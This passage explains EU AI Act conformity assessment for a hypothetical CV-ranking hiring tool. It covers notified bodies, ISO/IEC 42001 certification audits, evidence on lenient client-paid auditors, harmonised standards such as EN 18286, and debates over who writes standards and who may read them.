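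Part of the delay is because countries were late to name the authorities that designate notified bodies. A country can't designate any until it has a notifying authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name theirs, but most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports the same problem for medical devices, with some countries late in appointing the responsible authorities.

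To ease the shortage, the amended Act lets existing notified bodies for Annex I products also assess AI, if authorities have checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, they can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both laws.

A notified body can meet the January deadline by applying, even if it has not yet been accepted. The high-risk duties for Annex I products begin about six months later, on 2 August 2028. A recital describes the temporary power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it before those duties start, but the article itself contains only the application deadline. If a medical device maker's notified body is still waiting for a decision in August 2028, it could therefore be unclear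 whether that body may still assess the device's AI. The maker would do well to ask about the application long before then.

### The case for letting providers check themselves

Supporters of internal control argue that a provider knows its system better than any outsider could, that there are too few qualified assessors, that authorities can correct mistakes later, and that self-assessment keeps costs manageable. Together these arguments make a reasonable case for some self-assessment, but a weaker one for allowing it for every hiring tool, regardless of the provider's record or the quality of its evidence.

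The ranking tool's engineers know it best. They know which data sets they combined, what they tried and abandoned, and where the model tends to fail. An outsider would need weeks to learn some of this and might never learn the rest. That is a good reason for the provider to do most of the work, but a weak reason to let it be the only judge, because it loses sales if it finds a problem and so may not judge the system impartially. Smuha and colleagues, in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), argued that the draft Act left providers too much discretion and called for more independent control before systems reach the market. Outside assessment still uses the engineers' knowledge, because under Annex VII the provider writes the documentation and does its own tests, and the notified body reviews them.

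The shortage of assessors is the best argument for internal control at present. In the original Act's recitals, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had worked mainly on product safety and AI posed different risks. Someone who can test a lift may not know how to test a hiring tool for discrimination. If every provider in Annex III had needed a certificate by December 2027, many could have had to wait, and a hurried or poorly qualified assessor would have given job applicants little protection.

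The shortage of qualified assessors is partly a result of the rules. A testing company has little reason to train experts in recruitment software if no provider has to hire them and no member state can designate it for the work. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, but it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. That capacity is unlikely to grow without a requirement, and the lack of it then becomes a reason not to introduce one. Announcing a start date several years ahead would give assessors time to prepare, so the shortage supports a transition period more than a permanent exemption.

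The argument about later correction depends on authorities finding errors. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, announced that it had become the market surveillance authority for the AI Act on 29 July, so it could ask for the ranking tool's documentation once the high-risk duties apply. It is unclear whether authorities will have the staff to do this often. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even a well-funded authority would act only after the first harm. If a woman misses out on an interview in March because of a biased ranking and an inspector finds the fault in October, the employer has probably filled the post. She may not know that the tool was the reason. Later correction works better for faults that customers notice, such as a program that crashes, than for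 a bias that shows up only when someone compares thousands of applications.

The cost argument is stronger for small providers. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside assessment cost €60,000 over the four years of a certificate. For a company whose tool handled 300,000 applications over those years, that would be 20 cents per application. For a start-up that handled 3,000, it would be €20, possibly more than it charged. Requiring outside assessment for every provider could therefore drive out small companies and leave the market to large ones. But under internal control, rejected applicants still bear part of the harm from mistakes.

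Outside assessment also has weaknesses. Notified bodies are mostly private businesses under contract to the providers they assess, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement. Evidence from other industries and from the certification of management systems helps show how serious the problem is. Replacing internal control with a careless outside review would add expense, and the notified body's number next to the CE mark would wrongly suggest that the system had been carefully assessed.

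Article 43(6) allows for options between the two annexes by letting the Commission apply "parts" of the Annex VII procedure to the other uses in Annex III. For hiring tools, the Commission could require an outside examination of the technical documentation, including the bias tests, without periodic audits of the whole company. Outside assessors would then check whether the provider's own threshold and evidence are good enough, which is the decision for which self-assessment is weakest. This would cost less than the full procedure and need fewer assessors.

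The Commission would have to adopt a delegated act after weighing how well internal control prevents risks and whether enough notified bodies are available. Parliament or the Council could block the act by objecting within three months. Because Annex XIV has no code for recruitment systems, the Commission would also have to add one before any member state could designate an assessor for them.

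## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The AI Act lets the maker of the applicant-ranking tool check its own product, so a German employer that wants an outside opinion has to ask for one. The maker could offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as several real sellers of hiring software now do. The certificate would cover the maker's management system and not the tool, so its value to the employer would depend on what the auditors examined and how independent they were.

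### The company, its certifier and the accreditor

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, usually a private business, which an accreditor may have checked. For example, the certifier DQS (2026) announced that the US accreditor ANAB had accredited it in February 2026 to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. If DQS certified the ranking tool's maker, ANAB would have assessed DQS and DQS would have assessed the maker, but neither would have had to measure how the tool treats women.

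Certifiers don't have to be accredited. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* advises companies to choose one that is, and says that accreditors reassess certifiers every year. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, quotes a Canadian certifier who warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited bodies. His firm sells accredited certificates, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but a company that buys an unaccredited one does have to take the certifier's competence on trust.

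A company can also declare that it follows the standard without hiring a certifier. This may suit a start-up that wants the discipline of the standard and can't afford an audit, but its customers have to rely on the company's own claim.

Announcements don't always make clear which of these a company has. Workday (2025), which makes human resources software, announced that it had achieved "ISO 42001 accreditation". It had a certificate, since accreditation is for the bodies that issue certificates. Workday also announced that a second firm had attested its "alignment" with the NIST framework. The framework has no pass mark, so the assessor had to decide what counted as alignment.

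### From application to renewal

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all kinds of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to review certifiers, reproduces most clauses of both standards.

The company starts by telling the certifier what scope it wants, how it is organised and whether a consultant helped to build its management system. The certifier then calculates how long the audit should take. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table of auditor days, which the firm attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. For an AI headcount of 30, the table lists 8.5 days for an AI producer, 6 for a developer or provider, and 11.5 for a company with several roles.

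The ranking tool's maker has more than one role, so with 30 people working on AI it could expect an audit of about 11.5 auditor days, or 92 hours. That allows roughly two hours for each of the seven main clauses and 38 controls, including the time to write the report. An auditor can learn a good deal about how a company works in that time but can't redo its engineering.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mostly by reading documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They also judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. If it has never carried out an internal audit, for instance, they may postpone stage 2 until it has.

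In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. Suppose the ranking tool's maker has a rule that no version goes on sale without a bias test. An auditor could pick the March release, ask for the test report and ask the engineer who signed it what would have happened if the tool had failed the test.

Auditors look at samples, and they must tell the client at the closing meeting that this makes their conclusions uncertain. For example, if a company received 200 complaints last year and mishandled 10 of them, an auditor who reads 10 at random has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the mishandled ones. The same sample would almost certainly reveal a problem that affected half the complaints. Audits are therefore better at finding procedures that nobody follows than occasional failures.

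When auditors find a nonconformity, they must cite the specific requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would come close to consultancy. A *major* nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, such as a year of releases without a single bias test. A *minor* one might be a test report that lacks a signature. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has fixed any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the company's plan. If it can't verify the fix for a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

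People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. This prevents an auditor who has grown friendly with the client from deciding alone, although the decision-makers rely largely on that auditor's report.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, except in the year of renewal, and the first must come within 12 months. This audit is shorter than the original and need not cover the whole system, but it always covers complaints, internal audits, changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year, the certifier examines the whole system again. If the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the problem remains after that, the certifier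 withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed the first surveillance audit of this cycle a year later "with no findings". One would expect that result from a well-run system, but a lenient auditor could have reported the same, and an outsider can't tell from the announcement which explanation is right.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

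ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. AWS and Workday both received their certificates before then. Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and Sartoretto reports that the accreditor then began moving that certifier to the final version.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also have completed 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years. Team leaders must meet stricter requirements, which normally include supervised audits under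 someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few such people existed in 2025, the standard accepts experience with information security audits instead for up to two years after its year of publication.

One year of AI experience is not much for judging whether a ranking model treats older applicants fairly, so the standard also sets some requirements for the audit team as a whole. Between them, the auditors must understand bias, data quality, impact assessment and the client's technical field, which for a tool that reads CVs would include language processing. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. A technical expert can advise them, but the expert's hours don't count towards the required audit time.

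Certifiers must follow stricter independence rules for ISO/IEC 42001 than for other management systems. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits under any name, or outsource the certification audit. It may visit a client beforehand only to determine the scope of the audit and whether the client is ready. BSI (2025), a large certifier, sells a "pre-certification assessment" of this kind, in which it may not tell the client what to change.

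Clients can withhold some information from the auditors. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information, and if not, the audit can't go ahead. The ranking tool's maker could reasonably refuse to hand over applicants' CVs. An auditor could still check the procedure for selecting training data but would struggle to find out whether staff had followed it.

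ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how far the company can choose a convenient scope. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". On its plain wording, this requirement would stop the company from certifying its work on the ranking tool while leaving out the team that collects the training data, but it doesn't clearly stop the company from certifying only the program that books interviews.

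### Reading a certificate

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, is a typical example. It gives a certificate number, an issue date of 21 October 2025 and an expiry date three years later. It relates to the company's AI management system "as defined by the scope" and names version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025. The certificate doesn't list the controls the auditors considered, so a customer who wants to know them has to ask for that version of the statement.

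An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside body examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the organisation's AI management system met the standard's requirements within the stated scope. It does not show that any particular AI system is safe, fair or accurate. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The organisation may mention the certificate in its brochures but may not put the certifier's mark on a product.

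The certificate doesn't show that the company obeys the law. Auditors must consider whether the management system enables the company to meet its legal duties, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". For example, auditors would want to see that someone at the company follows changes to the AI Act, but they would not have to decide whether its examination of training data satisfies Article 10. The certificate also creates no legal presumption in the EU that the company complies with that article.

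The scope shows which part of a business the audit covered. The first AWS certificate covered four named services, so a customer who used a different AWS service for recruitment would have learned little from it. HRTech Cube's *Eightfold AI Achieves All Three Levels of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* describes a scope closer to the ranking tool. Eightfold sells software that matches people to jobs, and the scope includes risk management, data governance, human oversight and incident response for the AI in its platform. The "three levels" in the headline are Eightfold's roles as an AI developer, an AI provider and a user of other companies' AI. The standard has no levels, and holding three roles rather than one does not mean a company has passed a harder test of fairness.

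Some sellers claim more than a certificate can support. In *Sapia.ai certified to ISO/IEC 42001*, the hiring-AI company calls its certificate "independent proof that every part of our AI" follows a framework of integrity, accountability and fairness. Auditors check only a sample, so they can't prove anything about every part. Workday writes that its two evaluations validate its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing". This claim is more careful, because an auditor can check a commitment to fairness testing, but a hurried reader may think the software passed such a test. Certifiers add to the confusion. BSI tells potential clients that certification signals "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use", although ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a level of ethical performance.

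Suppose the ranking tool's maker obtains a certificate whose scope names the tool. A German employer could infer that the company assesses the tool's risks and its effects on applicants, has a way to handle complaints, and expects another audit within a year. This is useful because a company without such procedures is unlikely to notice when its tool goes wrong.

The employer would not learn from the certificate how well the tool performs. If the tool had missed the company's 80% minimum and the company had released it anyway, against its own procedure, an auditor who found the test report should have recorded a nonconformity. If the company had set the minimum at 65%, the same tool would have passed, and the auditor could only have asked how the company justified that figure.

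The employer should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate. It can also check the certificate with the certifier, which must normally confirm on request whether a client's certificate is valid and what its scope is.

### Auditors whom the client chooses and pays

The company under audit chooses and pays its certifier. If one certifier is known to be strict, the company can hire another, so each certifier has a reason to be a little more lenient than its rivals. An experiment on pollution audits in India provides the best evidence of how much this can affect audits.

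Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year to measure emissions and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

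*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers chose about half the plants at random, assigned each a random auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

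Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 41% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

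Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so a few dishonest firms can't fully explain the old results. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the random assignment, the fee, the repeat visits or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

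*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. This result is consistent with the payment problem, but the study wasn't an experiment, and the factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

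### The PIP breast implants

A client can also deceive an auditor who isn't trying to be lenient. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had certified PIP's quality system.

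According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the company's business records or test the implants. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

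The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but that they had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent. The EU's newer medical device law requires unannounced audits.

Like the audits at PIP, ISO/IEC 42001 audits are announced in advance, and the certifier must agree the dates with the client. It may visit unannounced in some circumstances, such as to investigate complaints, but not routinely. A company that wanted to hide an unfavourable bias test would have weeks to remove it from its records. The certifier also has no duty to test the product, although testing would have exposed the fraud at PIP directly.

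### Whether certification improves performance

Studies of older ISO standards offer some evidence that certification is associated with real changes. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that, among more than 3,000 industrial facilities in the United States, those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) found that, among nearly 1,000 companies in California, those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, were more likely to survive and had faster growth in sales and wages. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

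Well-managed companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. The researchers tried to correct for this by accounting for facilities' past records or by matching similar companies, but they couldn't assign certificates at random. The results also depend on what a company does after deciding to seek a certificate. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had done so superficially.

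There appears to be no comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is three years old, and few organisations can have completed a full certification cycle. A study would also need a measure of performance. Researchers can compare a factory's emissions before and after certification, but there is no equivalent public record of how hiring tools treat applicants.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues name ISO 14001 certification as a market in which the client chooses and pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 certification works the same way, which creates the same conflict of interest. The rules against consultancy stop a certifier from auditing its own advice, but the certifier still depends on the client's fee.

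The Gujarat figures do not apply to AI audits, and there is no reason to suppose that 29% of those are wrong. A plant in Gujarat had to hire an auditor and risked closure if its readings were too high, so it had a strong reason to want a false report. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and some companies seek certification because they want to find their weaknesses.

A certifier known for worthless certificates risks losing its clients and its accreditation. Accreditors also *witness* audits, meaning that they watch a certifier's auditors at work. Both safeguards depend on somebody noticing a bad audit. Auditors probably take more care than usual when they know the accreditor is in the room. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced and repeating the measurement. Customers are even less able to notice a bad audit, because they see the certificate but usually not the audit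 report.

Leniency may also be harder to detect in AI audits than in pollution audits. If two people measure the smoke from the same chimney a few days apart, a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether an impact assessment considers older applicants adequately, so a lenient judgement looks much like a reasonable one.

More specific requirements would help with this. Before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, Canada's accreditor ran a pilot that combined audits of organisations with reviews of particular AI products. Sartoretto reports that one lesson was that the standard is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules. ISO allows certifiers to build an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into a separate scheme for certifying AI products.

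A scheme for hiring tools could specify which groups to compare, which metric to use and how many applications to test. An accreditor could then pick some certified companies at random and have another laboratory repeat the calculation, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. The ranking tool's maker would still choose and pay its certifier, but a certifier that overlooked a failed bias test would run a real risk of being caught.

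## Who writes the detailed test of compliance

If a certification scheme for hiring tools were to fix the metric and sample size, someone would have to choose them. Under the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the company that makes the tool chooses most of these details. Under the AI Act, lawmakers wrote the general requirements and left the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which two private organisations draft at the European Commission's request. Only one of these standards was ready by early December 2026. It covers the provider's procedures and sets no limit on how biased a tool may be.

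### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU has divided the work on product rules this way since 1985. Laws on toys and other goods set out *essential requirements*, and standards bodies write the measurements and tests. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

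The process began in May 2023, when the Commission formally asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, for standards to support the AI Act, which was still a proposal. In June 2025 it replaced the request with one based on the final text. The new request covers data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and conformity assessment.

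CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, appoint its experts, who work by consensus. Seven Commission officials take part as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write any of the text. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

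A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. A German association of disabled jobseekers could object at this stage to a draft test for bias, if it had someone with the time and knowledge to read it. The members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote.

If the vote succeeds, the Commission assesses the standard with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting the law, which is difficult. For example, Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data, and a standard that specified how many applicants over 50 a provider's data must include would be interpreting that phrase.

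A standard that passes becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission can therefore refuse a standard, but it doesn't write one. It considers itself unable to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard complies with the law. Its main alternative is to adopt common specifications of its own. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

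### What the presumption of conformity does

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

Suppose a cited standard on data required a company that makes a hiring tool to test at least 500 applications from each group it compares. If the company tested 500 applications from women and 500 from men, an authority couldn't fault it merely for not testing 5,000. The authority would have to show that the company had misapplied the standard or that its data breached the Act anyway. Without the standard, the company would have to justify its choice of 500.

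Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can meet the Act in another way, but it must then describe its solution in detail in the technical documentation. The presumption also extends only as far as the standard does, and it is no defence against an applicant's claim under discrimination law. (For biometric systems, standards also affect whether the provider may check itself.)

A harmonised standard would leave the ranking tool's maker with less to decide about the test, but under internal control the maker would still judge whether it had passed.

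How much the standards limit the company's choices will depend on how detailed they are. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, some from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The Commission has requested standards for high-risk systems in general, including those for border control and recruitment. A standard that broad is more likely to specify a method than a threshold. It might specify how to compare the selection rates of women and men but let the provider decide whether a ratio of 80% is good enough. The presumption of conformity would then rest partly on a threshold the provider had chosen, and an authority would have little basis in the standard for challenging a lenient one.

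### Two missed deadlines and a first citation

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, then missed the extended deadline of August 2025 set by the Commission's new request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the CEN and CENELEC board responsible for timely delivery had adopted two decisions that autumn to support JTC 21.

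The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference was in the Official Journal. That was 18 months after the original deadline.

The others were still in development, according to the timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026. They include a risk management standard that would support Article 9. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models and pointed to a code of practice instead.

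If the ranking tool's maker follows EN 18286, its quality management system is now presumed to comply with Article 17. The standard should help it decide, for instance, what to put in its written procedure for reporting serious incidents. But the presumption doesn't cover the company's training data, accuracy or human oversight. Until more standards arrive, it must either interpret the requirements for those areas itself or work from drafts that may change.

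The Commission has said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The company could cite this guidance if an authority questioned its methods, but following it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry the presumption

An international standard can become a harmonised one. The EU harmonised ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as a European standard. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the harmonised standard for Article 17 and concluded that it couldn't. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

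Suppose the ranking tool often misreads the CVs of applicants who trained in Romania. Only 60 of them apply each year, no employer has complained, and a fix would cost €80,000. This is a small risk to the company's own objectives, such as keeping its customers. But under the AI Act it is a risk to the applicants' fundamental rights, regardless of the cost or the lack of complaints, and the provider must eliminate or reduce it through design as far as technically feasible.

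The contrast isn't complete, because the company's impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 also has to consider the applicants.

The table below compares the two standards. The entries for EN 18286 are based on Article 17, the article of the Act that this standard supports.

| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that provide AI systems | Any organisation that provides or uses AI |
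| Aim | Compliance with the AI Act | The organisation's own objectives for AI, including responsible use |
| Meaning of risk | Probability and severity of harm | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad |
| Systems covered | All the provider's high-risk systems under the Act | Those within the scope that the organisation sets |
| Leaving something out | The provider can scale its procedures to its size but must cover the topics in Article 17 | The organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason |
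| Legal effect in the EU | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | None under the AI Act |
| Outside check | None required for the ranking tool | An audit, if the organisation wants a certificate |

The difference in scope alone seems to justify the Commission's decision, since an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate need not cover the ranking tool.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse its document control, staff training and internal audits. It would have to add the Article 17 requirements that are specific to the AI Act, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for dealing with authorities.

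As the last two rows of the table show, EN 18286 has legal effect but doesn't require an outside check of the ranking tool's maker, and an audit usually comes only with ISO/IEC 42001, which has no legal effect. A German employer that wants both kinds of reassurance would have to ask the company to follow EN 18286 and also to hire an auditor.

### What a crosswalk can and cannot establish

A company with evidence for one document will naturally want to reuse it for another, and a crosswalk appears to show how. Human oversight is a good test. The NIST outcome Map 3.5 is that processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented". In its crosswalk, NIST matches this to three items of guidance in ISO/IEC 42001:

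- B.6.1.3, on processes for responsible design and development
- B.6.2.7, on technical documentation
- B.8.2, on documentation and information for users

NIST's table doesn't include the AI Act, but Article 14, on human oversight, is the obvious match. Articles 11 and 13, which cover technical documentation and instructions for use, also correspond to the second and third items.

Suppose the ranking tool's maker has a document for every entry in the row: a written oversight process, a design procedure and a manual that tells recruiters to look beyond the top of the list. But the tool's screen shows only five names, and recruiters have to go through three menus to see the rest. An auditor could find all the documents in order, and the tool could still fail Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

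To find out, the company might give 20 recruiters a list that ranks the best applicant ninth and count how many find her. If only two do, the company should redesign the screen. The crosswalk would help the company file the results under each document, but it contains no instruction to run the trial and doesn't specify how many recruiters need to succeed.

Dhiman explains that matched items aren't interchangeable because the three documents govern different things, so an activity under the NIST framework has to become both an organisational control and a record about a specific system to serve all three. The matches are also "many-to-many, not one-to-one". In NIST's crosswalk, the ISO guidance on assessing effects on individuals appears next to at least 16 outcomes, and a single impact assessment is unlikely to satisfy them all.

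Crosswalks can also disagree. Dhiman matches Article 14 to "Annex A oversight controls" in ISO/IEC 42001, although none of the 38 controls has oversight in its title. NIST instead matches Map 3.5 to guidance on design and documentation. Both choices are defensible, because anyone compiling a crosswalk has to decide how close a match must be.

A harmonised standard normally contains its own crosswalk, an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. The Commission gives this table legal weight by assessing and citing the standard. A consultant's table may be just as careful, but an authority doesn't have to presume compliance on the basis of it.

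### Who sits on the committee

Writing a standard involves technical choices, such as how to calculate a selection rate, and choices about rights, such as how large a difference in that rate between women and men is acceptable. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. On this view, an elected legislature, or at least a body that answers to one, should decide questions about rights.

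Critics also object to who sits on JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Of the committee's 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Civil society made up 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

The Commission gives a different account in its reply to the Ombudsman. It has no official figures but cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

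The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the questionnaire covered the same 143 people, moving seven consultants into the "independent" category would turn the corporate majority into a minority. An outsider can't easily check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

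The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who build such systems, and that companies are the main users of them. It adds that other interests have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group on quality and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also takes part.

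The EU pays for some of this. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, only part of which concerns AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process and with a lack of specialist skills.

The number of members is an imperfect measure of power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes. But they vote on a text that the experts have written, and an expert whose employer pays for the time can attend far more meetings than a volunteer. The Commission's argument about expertise is convincing for technical methods but much weaker for deciding how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Building a ranking tool doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much unfairness a rejected applicant should have to accept.

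If the standards leave such thresholds to providers, this objection applies less to the committee, but a single company then makes the decision, and it is even less representative. The critics' argument therefore supports having lawmakers or the Commission set the figures that affect rights, while engineers write the methods.

### Closed meetings and paid standards

CEN and CENELEC don't make their working documents available to outsiders. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to a code of conduct that participants hear about at the start of every meeting. Under that code, they should not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

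Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those it applies to its own expert groups, including public minutes, published affiliations and a duty on consultants to name their clients. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had already done more for AI than was usual for other standards, mentioning a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

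The Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a fair objection to the conflict rule but not to publishing affiliations, since a committee can include a Microsoft engineer and still disclose where she works. On disclosure, the Commission said that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

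That business model depends partly on selling standards, so people may have to pay to read rules with legal effect. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, one founded by the open-access campaigner Carl Malamud, later asked the Commission for copies of some standards, and it refused. In March 2024, the Court overturned the refusal, citing an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). Lawyers often call this the Malamud judgment (C-588/21 P).

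The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Since October, that should include EN 18286, so a start-up or a rejected applicant can ask the Commission for access instead of buying a copy. Standards are still sold after the judgment, and CEN and CENELEC still restrict how people may reproduce and distribute them, subject to the Court's ruling.

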